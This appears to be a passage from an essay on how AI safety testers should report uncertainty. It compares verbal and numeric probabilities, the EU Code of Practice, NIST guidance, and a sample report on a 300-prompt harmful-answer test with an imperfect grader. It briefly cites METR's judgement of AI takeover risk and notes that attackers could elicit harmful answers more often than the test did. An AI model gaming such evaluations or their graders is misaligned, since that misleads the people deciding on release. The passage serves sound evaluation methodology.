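METR concluded from the ceiling of 20 hours that the risk of an AI takeover through these dangers was "very low". There is a good case for using words rather than a number here, because most of the evidence for this step is not statistical. METR had read samples of the model's reasoning and knew how earlier agents behaved outside benchmarks. Some of those agents could solve hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. No formula turns such observations into a probability, and a figure like 0.7% would wrongly suggest that someone had calculated it.

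The case against reporting uncertainty in words is that readers interpret them differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent (1964) recalls that in 1951 he and his colleagues called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

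Official definitions also conflict. "Very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10% in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, but between 5% and 20% under US intelligence standards. A published scale does not solve the problem. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), volunteers who read sentences from IPCC reports gave estimates closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could consult its scale. They understood the sentences better when the range of probabilities appeared next to the words.

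These differences are large enough to change a release decision. The developer in the earlier example withholds a model if the probability that it exceeds the limit is above 4.76%, and the regulator does so above 0.5%. If a tester means 1% but reports only that the probability is "very low", the developer should release the model and the regulator should object, but neither can tell this from the report.

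Another problem is that levels such as OpenAI's "High" describe how capable a model is, not how sure the company is. A company could place a model below "High" with 1% doubt or with 30%. Anthropic's statement about Opus 4 is more informative. Anthropic said that it was in doubt and had therefore chosen stricter safeguards, though it did not say how large the doubt was.

A tester can avoid most of these problems by giving a rough range next to the word and labelling it as a judgement, such as "very unlikely (in our judgement, between 0.1% and 1%)". Experts may be unable to choose a single number within that range, but the developer with a threshold of 4.76% doesn't need one, because the whole range is below the threshold.

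### What official guidance asks for

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets providers express risk estimates in words. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires them to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may express the estimate as "a risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution, or in other adequate formats", and the examples include the word "moderate" on its own.

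The code is more demanding about the safety margin and supporting evidence than about the estimate itself. Companies must include a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. In a report to the EU's AI Office, they must justify this margin and name foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold. They must also supply all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

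The code requires evaluations to be free of methodological shortcomings, and companies may show this with, for example, "large enough sample sizes" and measures of statistical significance and power. It does not set a sample size, a confidence level or the width of the safety margin. It suggests that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations, whereas METR had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

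Measurement error also affects whether an outside evaluation takes place. A company can skip the evaluation if its new model is similarly safe to an earlier one. One condition for this is that the new model's benchmark scores are no higher, "within a negligible margin of error". On a benchmark with 100 questions, two equally good models that each answer half correctly on average would typically differ by about 7 points if their results were independent, so a small benchmark cannot show that the difference is negligible.

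The code binds only companies that sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code's effect depends on how widely companies adopt it. The EU's AI Act binds all providers of models with systemic risk, and signing the code does not prove that a company complies with the Act. The public also sees less than the AI Office does, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

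In the United States, NIST's guidance deals more directly with statistics. In its 2026 report on statistical models, NIST argues that evaluators should explicitly choose a model for their analysis and disclose its assumptions. Its comparison of 22 language models shows that the usual standard error, the standard deviation divided by √n, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. To judge an error bar, a reader therefore needs to know which of the two the evaluator wanted to estimate. NIST leaves the choice of method to the evaluator.

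NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* has a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST collected comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, and following it is voluntary.

Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the EU, the UK and the US, have since built on this draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure in advance, check whether they have enough test items and validate automatic graders against human judgements. It does not cover how to interpret results, or how to test safeguards, agents or how likely models are to behave in certain ways. It therefore covers neither the harm rate in the 300-trial example nor METR's time horizon.

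### A model report

A tester can report the essentials of the 300-trial example in about 120 words. Suppose she used an automatic grader and tried it on 20 answers that she knew to be harmful. She might write:

> We estimated the probability that this model version, at default settings, answers harmfully to a prompt drawn at random from our written distribution. We fixed the sample in advance at 300 prompts and sent each once. Our automatic grader flagged none of the answers. Assuming independent prompts and correct grading, the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is 0.99%. The grader caught only 18 of 20 answers that we knew were harmful, so the bound is probably too low. If the grader misses one harmful answer in ten, the bound is 1.1%. Determined attackers would write more effective prompts than ours, so they would probably get harmful answers more often. The test cannot distinguish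 between rates below about 0.1%. We will supply all prompts, answers and grades on request.

The second analysis matters to a developer whose limit is 1%, because it raises the bound from 0.99% to 1.1%. A report that gave only the first bound would have made the result look acceptable. Even 1.1% may be too low, since 20 answers are too few to estimate precisely how often the grader fails. The exact one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for the share it catches is 72%, which would raise the bound to 1.4%.

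The tester leaves readers to judge whether the model is safe enough by applying their own priors and loss functions to her data.
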